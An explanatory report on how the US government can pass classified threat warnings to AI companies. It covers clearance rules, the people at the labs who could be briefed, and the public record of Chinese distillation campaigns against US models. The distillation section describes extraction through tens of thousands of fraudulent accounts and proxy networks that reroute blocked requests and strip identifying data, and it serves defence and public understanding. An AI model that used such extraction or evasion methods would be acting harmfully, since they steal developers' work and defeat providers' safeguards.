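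Moss's Pentagon work gives her a clearance, but it doesn't automatically give her a need to know about Vogel. Under the definition in both orders, she only has to assist in a governmental function. Catching a foreign spy is such a function, and the FBI could reasonably decide that Moss would be assisting in it. Officials can therefore brief her or truthfully say that she has no need to know.

Under the 1995 order, whoever lawfully held classified information decided who else needed it. The 2009 order defines need to know as a determination "within the executive branch". On a literal reading, Moss has to ask the FBI before telling a colleague about Vogel, even if the colleague also has a clearance.

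Pryce is not an American citizen, and Executive Order 12968 generally limits eligibility for access to classified information to citizens with a completed background investigation. An agency may give a foreign employee limited access if it has compelling mission-related reasons and the person has special expertise. The access must be for a specific programme, project or contract, and investigators must be able to examine the person's previous ten years. The person may not see anything at a higher level than the United States could release to their own country. Pryce would meet this last condition more easily than a Chinese security engineer would, because Washington shares a great deal with London, but an agency would still have to go to considerable trouble to give him access.

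An employee with a clearance also gives up some privacy. They must agree in writing to let investigators see their bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records while they have access and for three years afterwards. Investigators may use this consent only on certain grounds, such as credible information that the employee is passing secrets to a foreign power. A security engineer who joined an AI company to work on software might reasonably decline a clearance on these terms.

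### Four routes to a warning

Moss got her clearance through contract work. Under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the government's industrial security rules, a company must hold a facility clearance before its employees can work with classified information under a contract. An agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company for work that requires access. Officials then examine whether foreign owners or investors could influence the company, and its most senior manager needs a clearance too. The invented company put its Pentagon work in a subsidiary so that Moss, rather than the parent company's chief executive, would be the senior manager who needed a clearance.

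The contract also limits who else can get a clearance. Executive Order 12968 forbids agencies to request or approve more access than the work requires, so the company can't use a contract for an office assistant to clear its whole security team as a precaution. But agencies generally have to accept a clearance that another agency has granted, so the FBI would not have to investigate Moss again.

A contract can also bring regular warnings. Since 2007 the Defense Department has run a voluntary programme that exchanges threat intelligence, some of it classified, with its contractors in near real time. The programme exists to protect the department's information on contractors' networks. An AI company's model weights would not normally count as the department's information, but a warning about a server used by hackers would help protect the weights too if the hackers used the same server to target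 them.

An employee who doesn't work on a government contract needs a sponsor to get a clearance. *Executive Order 13549* (2010) lets any agency sponsor state, local, tribal and private-sector people. Homeland Security processes the application, normally at the sponsor's expense, and the sponsor must check periodically that the person still needs access. Clearances go no higher than Secret unless the sponsor finds, case by case, a demonstrated need for higher access. Officials would therefore have to make that finding for anyone who needed to know that a warning came from an informant.

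The order defines the private sector mainly as people who help protect critical infrastructure, such as the owners of facilities that the secretary of homeland security has designated and the employees who guard them. It also covers anyone not eligible under the industrial security rules if the secretary determines that they need a clearance. An AI company's employee can therefore qualify even if the company is not considered critical infrastructure, but an agency must be willing to pay for the application and explain why the employee needs access.

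The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can give companies access to classified threat information in two ways. Under its Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program, as ODNI, DHS, DoD and DOJ described it in 2016, a company signs a research agreement and its staff can become eligible for clearances to view the information. Executive Order 13691 of 2015 also added DHS to the agencies that oversee industrial security. DHS can decide on access to classified information for companies that have joined a designated infrastructure programme by agreement, even if they have no contract to sell the government anything.

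A one-time read-in is quicker and narrower. The FBI gives known or potential victims of hacking "temporary security clearances" for specific information that could stop an ongoing threat, according to the same procedures. Executive Order 12968 offers several legal bases for this:

- An agency may grant access for a one-off project after a normal investigation.
- In exceptional circumstances, it may grant access while the investigation is still under way, but only to particular categories of information.
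- It may raise someone who already has a clearance to a higher level for up to 180 days, with a written record of what the person sees.

The FBI could use a one-time read-in to show Moss the Top Secret version, if the CIA and the NSA agreed. Officials may do this only if they don't expect the need for higher access to recur. A company dealing with one recruiter could meet that condition, but a company with valuable models might not, because foreign services would probably keep coming back. Officials used one-time read-ins to warn companies in other industries in 2018 and 2019.

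In an emergency, an agency head can authorize sharing classified information with someone who has no clearance. The exception covers even originator-controlled reports, and the recipient need not be an American. Officials must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and promptly inform the originator. The FBI could use the exception to brief Pryce if Reece's service planned to kidnap Vogel, but two dinners and an offer of money would hardly count as an emergency.

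Employees can read the text below a classified report's tear line without a clearance, because that text is unclassified. The FBI writes two kinds of unclassified notices for companies. Private Industry Notifications explain a threat, and FLASH reports give technical details for immediate action. Anyone at the company can read these notices, and the company can process them with its software.

The four routes would work out like this for Moss and Pryce:

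| Route | Who has to agree | Highest level | Moss | Pryce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance under a contract | The agency or contractor that needs the work done | Whatever the work requires | Already has one, at Secret | Only limited access, as a foreigner |
| Sponsored clearance | An agency willing to vouch for the need and normally pay | Secret, or higher case by case | Doesn't need one | Only limited access, as a foreigner |
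| One-time read-in | The briefing agency and, where required, the originators | Whatever they approve | Top Secret, for up to 180 days | Realistically only in an emergency |
| Tear line | The originators | Unclassified | Yes | Yes |

Homeland Security also found a way to use classified indicators without briefing the company. Under its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme, as it stood in 2016, the department gave the indicators to qualified commercial providers, which used them to protect their customers. If the NSA allowed it, a provider could block the first server for the AI company without Pryce knowing. This wouldn't work for Vogel, because a provider filters network traffic and can't intervene at a dinner.

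In principle, an agency determined to warn an AI company can nearly always find a lawful way. But each route depends on an agency's decision to use it, and none gives a company the right to demand a warning. An agency can also end a person's access by deciding that he or she no longer needs it, and Executive Order 12968 makes that decision conclusive.

### The 2015 law and its expiry date

Section 103 of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Sharing of information by the Federal Government*, directs the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the secretaries of defense and homeland security to issue procedures for sharing classified indicators. The procedures must provide for timely sharing with representatives of companies "that have appropriate security clearances", and for sharing what the officials can declassify. The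 officials issued joint procedures in 2016. The section does not require them to warn any particular company, and it grants nobody a clearance. The U.S. Code also requires a report that counts the clearances the government authorised, among other things.

The Act covers information about attacks on servers much better than information about recruiters. Its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes tricks that lead an employee to help a hacker "unwittingly", such as a fake login page. If Vogel ever agreed to copy files for Reece, he would be doing it knowingly, and Reece could recruit him over dinner without any hacking.

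A temporary extension keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026. The Act was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), it lapsed during the government shutdown that autumn and again early in 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed the latest extension on 2 September 2026 as part of a stopgap spending law.

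Banks, utilities and other industries want a longer renewal, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill whose Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035 and require the government to be able to give technical help to companies that use what it shares, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). But in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, voting 50 to 46 when 60 votes were needed. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

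If the Act lapsed, the FBI could still brief Moss, because the executive orders on access don't depend on the Act. But companies would lose legal protection for sharing indicators with the government or each other, and their lawyers would probably tell them to share less. Business groups told House leaders that a lapse would put Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, "fundamentally at risk". They were lobbying for the extension, but the concern is plausible, since a clearinghouse needs companies to send it information.

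### The briefing

Moss could hear the Secret version at the FBI's San Francisco office, so the company would not need a secure room of its own. If it wanted to hold briefings or keep classified documents on its own premises, officials would have to inspect and approve the space under the industrial security rules. Top Secret intelligence about an informant would normally require a specially built room protected against eavesdropping.

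Moss signs a nondisclosure agreement if her existing one doesn't cover the subject, and the agent explains how to protect the information and what happens to people who don't. The agent then describes Reece, names Vogel and reads out the two server addresses. Moss can take notes, but a summary of classified information carries the same classification as the original, so her notes would have to stay in an approved place. She also can't type the second address into the company's firewall, because the firewall is on an ordinary network and uncleared engineers can read its settings.

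This problem is especially awkward for threat intelligence. A general can move his tanks in response to a secret report without copying the report anywhere, but a company that wants to block a server has to put the server's address into its systems. An indicator that stays secret is therefore nearly useless to the company. The agent should bring the address of the first server on a separate, unclassified sheet, and Moss should ask for one if the agent doesn't.

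Before she leaves the room, she should also settle what the company may do. The joint procedures of 2016 require agencies to follow any instructions the originator has given for using downgraded information. The CIA might allow the company to check the access of everyone on Vogel's team but not to question him. The NSA might allow someone to watch for traffic to the second server, provided nobody blocks it. Without such instructions, Moss knows who is in danger but not what she may do about it.

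### What Moss may tell Pryce

Moss can give Pryce everything in the unclassified column. She can tell him that foreign spies are posing as investors to meet AI engineers, and ask him to block the first server and search old logs for it. He can share this with his staff, subject to any conditions the FBI has attached, because the Act requires companies to respect lawful restrictions on an indicator.

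She can't tell Pryce about Vogel, Reece or the second server. She can't ask him for Vogel's login records, because he would see whose records she wanted. If he noticed Reece's name in the office visitor log and asked whether this was the man, she couldn't confirm it. Even if a newspaper published an article about Vogel, she couldn't discuss it with Pryce, the one colleague whose job is to deal with it, because under the White House's classification order a leak does not automatically declassify the information.

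*Secrecy News*, the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, noted this difficulty when Obama opened the clearance programme to state officials and companies. Its *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* says that sharing with someone who has a clearance also means "information non-sharing" with colleagues who don't, and that some qualified people may choose to go without a clearance. A head of security might sensibly make the same choice. If Pryce could get a clearance and learned about Vogel that way, he might have to be more careful about a routine check of Vogel's account than if he had never heard the warning.

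Moss has several options, all through the government. She can ask the FBI for a fuller tear line, perhaps one that includes Reece's cover name and a photograph but omits Vogel. She can ask an agency to arrange limited access for Pryce. She can also challenge the classification. People who lawfully hold classified information are "encouraged and expected" to do so if they believe in good faith that the classification is wrong, and the order protects them from retaliation and allows an appeal to an interagency panel. A challenge might help with a rule that repeatedly causes problems, but it is unlikely to be resolved before Reece's next dinner.

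If she tells Pryce anyway, she risks prison. Section 793 of Title 18 of the United States Code, part of the Espionage Act, makes it a crime to willfully give national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it. Section 798 covers disclosing intelligence from intercepted foreign communications, such as the second server's address. Each carries a maximum sentence of ten years. A prosecutor might well decline to charge a manager who was trying to stop a theft, but Moss would have no guarantee of that.

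An agency could punish her more easily by revoking her access. The classification order allows this even when a government contractor discloses secrets through negligence. If she lost access, the subsidiary would need a new manager before it could continue its Pentagon work.

### What the company may do about Vogel

If the FBI does clear the company to know Vogel's name, the company might be tempted to fire him. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, but not because of their national origin. Firing a German engineer after a warning about foreign spies would raise the question of whether the company fired him for being German. The Civil Rights Act has an exception for jobs with national security requirements that the employee hasn't met. Vogel's job doesn't require a clearance, so the exception would be unlikely to protect the company.

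The company would also struggle to defend the dismissal in court, because it may not reveal the warning that prompted it. The government could ask the judge to exclude the evidence as a state secret. Vogel might lose a case he should have won, or the company might lose because it couldn't explain its decision. The 2015 Act protects companies from liability for monitoring systems and sharing indicators, but not for dismissing people.

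An applicant who is denied a clearance gets more protection than Vogel would. Under Executive Order 12968, the applicant is entitled to as full a written explanation as national security permits, a chance to reply, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Vogel has none of these rights because he never applied for a clearance. He also can't use a state privacy law to get the warning from his employer, because Executive Order 13549 keeps shared information under federal control and overrides state laws that would require its disclosure.

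The 2015 Act gives privacy some protection, but its rule suits warnings about servers better than warnings about people. Before an agency shares an indicator, it must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat. A company can block a server without knowing Vogel's name, so an agency sharing the addresses under the Act would normally remove the name. A warning about Reece would lose most of its value if Reece's name were removed.

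The company's safest course is to take only measures it could justify without the warning. For example, it could remind all its engineers to report approaches from investors, reduce the number of people who can copy model weights, and check the logs of a whole team. If the check found that Vogel had copied files to a private account, the company would have evidence it could show him and a judge. His lawyer would still ask why it had chosen that team. Moss couldn't reveal the reason without permission, and she couldn't lie under oath.

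Vogel is often the best person to tell. An FBI agent could warn him, with the CIA's agreement, that his investor may be working for a foreign government. Nobody at the company would need a clearance for that conversation. Vogel could then tell Pryce about the dinners, because what he remembers of them isn't government information. This only works if the FBI believes he is innocent. If it suspects that he has already accepted Reece's offer, it will want to watch him and may prefer that neither he nor the company knows.

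## The people at AI companies who could receive classified briefings

Moss and Pryce are invented, but real AI companies also seem to have different people holding clearances and making security decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ people with clearances, mainly to serve the government as a customer, and both have hired former intelligence officers to guard against spies. The two groups may overlap, but no public information shows how much. There appears to be no published count of cleared employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI.

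### What the job requires

Anyone who receives classified warnings for a company needs a clearance at the right level. A Secret clearance might be enough to receive the address of a server. Warnings based on informants or intercepted messages are usually sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a restricted category that requires separate approval on top of a Top Secret clearance. This combination appears in job advertisements as "TS/SCI".

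The person being briefed needs technical skill because she can't bring an engineer into the room. If an FBI agent mentions hackers who steal login tokens, she has to know that changing everyone's password may not keep the hackers out.

The person who receives the briefings also needs authority and her colleagues' trust. She may have to ask an engineering manager to suspend someone's access the same day without giving a reason, though most managers would want one. Foreign colleagues may also wonder whether she reports on them to the FBI. Two people could share the job, but they could discuss a warning only if both were cleared to know it.

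Four groups of employees and advisers look like candidates:

| Group | Example | Likely reason for a clearance | What they could do about a recruiter like Reece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | OpenAI's head of corporate security | An agency sponsors them to receive warnings | Check logs, cut access, warn staff |
| Engineers serving government customers | OpenAI engineers working with the Pentagon | Their contract requires it | Little outside their own project |
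| Policy staff | OpenAI's head of national security policy | Meetings or tests with agencies | Put officials in touch with the security team |
| Board members and advisers | Retired general Paul Nakasone | Other work for the government | Press executives to act |

### Security staff

Aristedes Mahairas spent nearly 24 years at the FBI before OpenAI made him global head of corporate security in August 2025, according to Constantin. He presumably knows how the FBI runs a counterintelligence case and whom to call about one. He may not have a clearance now, because officials normally end a person's access when he leaves the job that required it. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, held the same post at Palantir for more than six years, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Neither man's current clearance status is public.

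OpenAI's *Head of Industrial Security* (2025), a job advertisement, comes closest to a public description of the liaison job. The successful candidate would liaise with the government "to ensure timely awareness of potential threats" and pass information securely to the relevant teams. OpenAI wanted someone with an active TS/SCI clearance and at least ten years' experience. The liaison duty takes up one line in a long list, and most of the rest is about building secure rooms, managing clearances and passing federal inspections for government contracts. The advertisement doesn't mention any power over who can access OpenAI's own secrets.

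An investigator would be better placed to look into Vogel. OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with experience in fields such as counterintelligence to run cases lasting months, some of them about insiders. It listed a clearance, or willingness to obtain one, as desirable rather than required, so the job probably doesn't depend on regular classified briefings. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes a separate team that tracks people who try to break into the company's systems or misuse its models. That team could use the server addresses if they were unclassified.

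OpenAI once advertised for a *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* who would maintain "active liaison" with law enforcement and intelligence agencies so that they shared threat intelligence promptly. A later advertisement with the same title focuses on physical threats to staff and executives, and mentions neither intelligence agencies nor a clearance. OpenAI may have moved the liaison work to another team or decided not to advertise it.

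Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, counted 33 people whom Anthropic had hired into counterintelligence roles by November 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's figure rose from nine to 22, according to CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence?*. These figures don't show how many of the hires hold clearances, and a former CIA officer can look for suspicious downloads without one. They also depend on which jobs Revelio counts as counterintelligence.

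### Engineers cleared to serve government customers

The evidence of actual clearances is much better for staff who work on government contracts. OpenAI promises in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that cleared engineers will help the government use its models, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a "high-volume" queue that includes clearance checks, access requests and briefings. This suggests that many employees have clearances or are applying for them, but it doesn't show how many, because one employee can generate several requests.

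OpenAI's job advertisement *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* describes a manager who runs security for the company's most restricted government projects and can stop any activity that breaks the security requirements. Those requirements protect the government's secrets. The advertisement doesn't extend the manager's authority to OpenAI's own secrets, such as the training methods that Reece wants from Vogel.

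Anthropic's programme began at least partly with safety testing. An early job advertisement, *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, linked the role to tests with government agencies for risks such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By August 2026 the company's industrial security team was handling facility clearances and cleared staff for both Pentagon and intelligence contracts. Anthropic's *Personnel Security Management Specialist* describes the new recruit as the "second hire" on that team since the programme began. Two people may be enough to keep the clearance records in order, but they would struggle to run a warning service for a large company as well.

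The best evidence that Anthropic has cleared employees comes from its lawsuit challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, states that the government "has consistently provided the security clearances" that the company's staff needed for classified work, as quoted by longform.social. According to AIChief, a witness for Anthropic named Ramasamy said in a declaration that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared staff had developed the models meant for classified use. He was testifying for one side and is unlikely to know about every rival's staff. If he is right, Anthropic has employees who could understand a classified warning about training methods without having it explained to them.

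People at AI companies who hold clearances for Pentagon projects might still never receive a classified briefing, because a clearance doesn't establish a need to know. Anthropic's structure could also delay a warning. *Head of Resilience Operations*, an Anthropic job advertisement, lists insider risk and public-sector security as separate parts of the security department, although their leaders sit on the same leadership team. The public-sector leader would be more likely to have a clearance, much like Moss. But the company intended the two parts to work together, since its advertisement for a *Head of Public Sector Security* includes cooperation with the teams that protect its buildings and information.

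For the other four companies, the evidence is mostly indirect. Pentagon officials have said that xAI's and OpenAI's models have been approved to run on classified systems, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). xAI probably needs cleared engineers to support its models there, but how many it has isn't public. Google and Microsoft were among the four companies that won a Pentagon cloud-computing contract in 2022 covering all levels of classification, so both must have cleared staff, though these may not include the people who guard Google's Gemini models. At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, Constantin reports. These restrictions make it easier to act on a warning about a visitor, but they don't show whether anyone at the lab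 has a clearance.

### Policy staff

Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told about fifty federal cyber defenders at an event in Washington that the company hoped to build channels for sharing threat intelligence across sectors. The event launched a hacking-defence model that OpenAI wanted agencies to use. Baker may also have meant warnings to OpenAI, but her remark fits a plan to help other organisations, such as water utilities, at least as well.

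Policy employees at AI companies have often worked for government agencies. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of federal partnerships in 2025, had worked for the Army, the Justice Department, ODNI and Obama's National Security Council, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI's job posting *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* lists a TS/SCI clearance among the qualifications for a person who would manage relations with agencies that test how well its models can hack. Technical colleagues would often design and run the tests.

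Anthropic's policy staff also deal with Congress. Chhabra testified for the company before a group of senators in December 2025 (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). None of this work involves deciding which engineers lose access to a model.

An official with a warning may call someone he already knows at the company, such as the policy director. If she hears the classified details, she may be unable to share them with anyone who can use them. She would do better to take the call without asking for those details and introduce the official to the head of security.

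### Board members and advisers

Nakasone has the most impressive record of anyone on these lists. He directed the NSA under Trump and Biden and retired in February 2024, according to the Associated Press (2024). OpenAI appointed him to its board and its safety and security committee that June. The Washington Times described him as a facilitator between spies and AI makers. He can tell OpenAI's executives what the NSA is likely to have and how to ask for it. But board members don't usually review access logs themselves, and his NSA career doesn't show whether he has a clearance today.

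Even if Nakasone has a current clearance, it might not help OpenAI. If he learned about a plot while advising an agency, he couldn't tell the company unless officials agreed.

Anthropic set up a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. Its members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA director of cybersecurity, according to ExecutiveBiz, as well as Roy Blunt, a former senator who sat on the Select Committee on Intelligence. Anthropic presented the council as a way to deepen partnerships with government and develop standards for national security uses of AI. The members would be well suited to advise on setting up a briefing programme, but they are outside advisers, so someone on the staff would still have to run it.

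Unlike the other people who might be briefed, directors can overrule the chief executive. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip company Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after reports of two affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy. A security chief warned about her own boss is in an awkward position. "Security teams don't have a veto," Kathy Lavinder, a recruiter who specialises in security jobs, told Reuters, the newspaper's source. A cleared director could take the matter to the board, if the government allowed it.

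### Authority and trust

Security staff don't always prevail over other employees either. The Indian Express reports, citing anonymous sources, that before and after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI employees complained about lax security to top executives and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI defends its security programme. Still, someone with a classified warning would be asking the same managers to accept delays, and could show them less evidence than those employees did.

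In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, one person told The Indian Express. This is an encouraging sign, but it also suggests that a liaison at OpenAI would need the support of someone like Sottiaux, who can reassign engineers. If he has no clearance, the liaison can't share a classified warning with him, so she has to win his support before the first one arrives. Perhaps they could agree on a standing rule that certain requests take effect at once and are explained later, if at all.

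### Employees who are not American citizens

Citizenship narrows the choice further. Mint reports that much of the world's top AI talent comes from China, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals. Suppose only three of the eight engineers who control access to a company's model weights are American. An agency could consider those three for ordinary clearances, but the other five would be in Pryce's position. If the best engineer of the eight is a Chinese citizen, the company will probably have to send somebody else to the briefing.

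Naturalised Americans are eligible for clearances, though investigators will ask about relatives and money abroad. Some foreign employees may already hold clearances from allied governments. Anthropic lists experience with clearance programmes in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an advantage for its personnel security job, perhaps because it expects to deal with such employees. A British clearance wouldn't entitle its holder to an American briefing, but an American agency could take it into account when deciding whether to grant access.

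American law restricts employers from preferring citizens over many permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. An AI company that hired only citizens for its security team, in the hope of receiving classified briefings some day, would have a weaker justification than one with a contract that requires clearances now. It would also lose good engineers in a field where experienced people are already scarce.

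In the Anthropic case, the government argued that the company's employment of foreign nationals was a security risk. Ramasamy replied that Anthropic's staff go through the government's vetting for clearances. This is a good answer for the staff who have been vetted, but most of the foreign nationals can't be among them.

Briefings could also damage trust inside a team. If only the three Americans may hear warnings, and they then start checking their Chinese colleagues' accounts, the other five will notice. They might stop reporting odd approaches from strangers, and those reports are one of the few ways a company can find out about somebody like Reece on its own. Sharing the secret part with only one or two people and applying the resulting checks to everyone would do less harm.

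### Smaller developers without government contracts

A start-up with thirty employees and no government work has no contract through which to get anyone a security clearance. It might happen to employ a former soldier who still has a clearance through the reserves. An agency could also sponsor an employee, but it would first have to notice the company and decide that its model was worth the expense.

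A small AI developer would have trouble hiring a counterintelligence specialist. Most such jobs at AI and chip companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, The Straits Times reports, and demand for specialists exceeds supply. The person in charge of security may instead be the engineer who runs the servers. That engineer could block a hostile IP address within minutes but might not be a US citizen. Noncitizens are generally ineligible for the security clearance needed to receive a classified briefing.

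For such a company, an unclassified tear line is probably more useful than any clearance, because the engineer himself can use it. The agent who calls may first have to convince him that the call is really from the FBI, since a careful engineer should distrust a stranger who claims to be from the FBI and asks about the company's servers.

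## What AI companies are publicly known to have been told

A company that gets a call from the FBI has little reason to announce it, and a company that hears something classified may not repeat it. The public record therefore probably understates what agencies have told AI companies, and silence about a company is weak evidence that nobody has warned it. These are the main exchanges since 2024 that have left a public trace, together with the private warnings that outsiders can only infer:

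| What passed | When | From whom to whom | Classified? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that a chatbot user wants help with a nuclear weapon | By August 2025 | National Nuclear Security Administration to Anthropic | The expertise was, the list handed over was not | Both sides have described it |
| Tactics and names of foreign distillers | Promised in April 2026 | White House to AI companies | Unknown | One side's promise, delivery unknown |
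| Reasons for taking two Anthropic models offline | June 2026 | Government to Anthropic | Unknown | Anthropic disputes them |
| Names and methods of six Chinese distillers | 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI to everyone | No | Published by the agencies, and partly by companies before them |
| A hidden recorder at OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI to the FBI | No | Both sides have described it |
| A general warning about espionage | October 2026 | Director of National Intelligence to all companies | No | Given on television |
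| Warnings about particular spies or hackers | Since 2024 | Agencies to AI companies | Some probably | Inferred from the agencies' powers and motives |

### How the companies caught the distillers

The public record is longest on distillation, and it begins with the companies' own investigations. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

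In February 2026, three American companies disclosed attempts to copy AI models. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models, partly through "new, obfuscated methods", as quoted in Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models*. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

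Anthropic also explained that it identified who ran the accounts partly by comparing IP addresses and request metadata. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in sync, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. It matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms.

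Anthropic did not credit any intelligence agency. It would have had to omit a classified tip, but the evidence it listed is enough to explain how it could have identified the laboratories without one. A company can therefore sometimes identify the laboratory behind an attack on its own, at least when the laboratory's staff are careless. It can also learn a good deal about the attacker's habits. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on, and saw it move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

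Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", so it was giving the government information about distillers by February at the latest. In June it also told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), an AI-generated digest.

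The White House made its first detailed public accusation in a memorandum of 23 April, in which it promised to tell companies about distillers' tactics and identities. Just Security quotes the White House's claim in the memorandum that the government has information about the campaigns. But the memorandum named no Chinese company, and its details were close to what Anthropic had already published. Kratsios wrote on X that the attackers used "tens of thousands of proxies", and Anthropic had described 24,000 accounts and a single network of more than 20,000. Kratsios may have had intelligence with similar numbers or may have been repeating Anthropic's.

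According to Hindustan Times, a person familiar with officials' own findings told reporters in April that officials estimated distillation was costing Silicon Valley billions of dollars a year in profit. That estimate might help justify sanctions, but it wouldn't help an engineer decide which accounts to close.

That summer Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to build its own model, K3. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) dates the accusation to July, while CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* dates it to June. Anthropic's February post could not have covered this, because Fable came out later. The evidence may have come from Anthropic's logs or from intelligence about Moonshot, and Kratsios's accusation doesn't show which.

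### The advisory of 8 September 2026

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, is the government's most detailed public account of the copying. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They listed the American models each company had used and the skills it was after, such as coding or legal work. They marked the document TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it.

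The agencies also gave advice on detection. An account that runs around the clock is suspicious because a human user would sleep. So is a new subscription that reaches its maximum usage almost at once, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). By February, Anthropic had built tools to spot coordinated accounts, so this advice would have been more useful to a company that was just starting.

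Much of the rest was public already:

| Point in the advisory | Where it had appeared before |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax copied Claude | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba copied Claude | Anthropic's complaint to the Senate, June |
| Moonshot used Fable 5 to build K3 | Kratsios's accusation, summer |
| MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Anthropic, February |
| DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step | Anthropic, February |
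| StepFun and Z.AI copied American models | Not in Anthropic's February post |
| The Chinese government probably knew | Not in Anthropic's February post |

The agencies openly drew on information from the companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they cited industry disclosures about proxy networks that ran tens of thousands of accounts. CyberScoop lists agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision among the skills Moonshot was after. Anthropic had listed the same skills in February, in almost the same words.

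The most promising new material describes what happens inside the Chinese companies. The agencies described systems that reroute requests when a provider blocks them, automatically strip out identifying data, and test the answers for signs that the provider is tampering with them. They also matched copied models to the products trained on them, such as GPT-4o to Moonshot's Kimi K2. An American company sees the requests arrive but normally can't see the software that sent them or the training run that used the answers. The agencies could have learned this by spying on the Chinese companies, or worked some of it out from published research and American companies' logs, but they didn't explain which.

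The advisory's coverage of four American companies is useful in itself. Anthropic could see what Moonshot did with Claude, but it would not have known that Moonshot was also using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI unless those companies told it.

Some details can't be right as written. The agencies said that DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025 and used the results in R1 and V3. But their list of copied models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, before both. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant its later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, and seems to count one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. These errors don't undermine the main accusation, but they suggest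 that somebody merged lists from several places without checking them closely.

The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. SecureWorld points out that they offered no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, citing its scale and sophistication. In the spring, Just Security had noted that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The advisory added an official judgment on that question but little evidence that readers could check.

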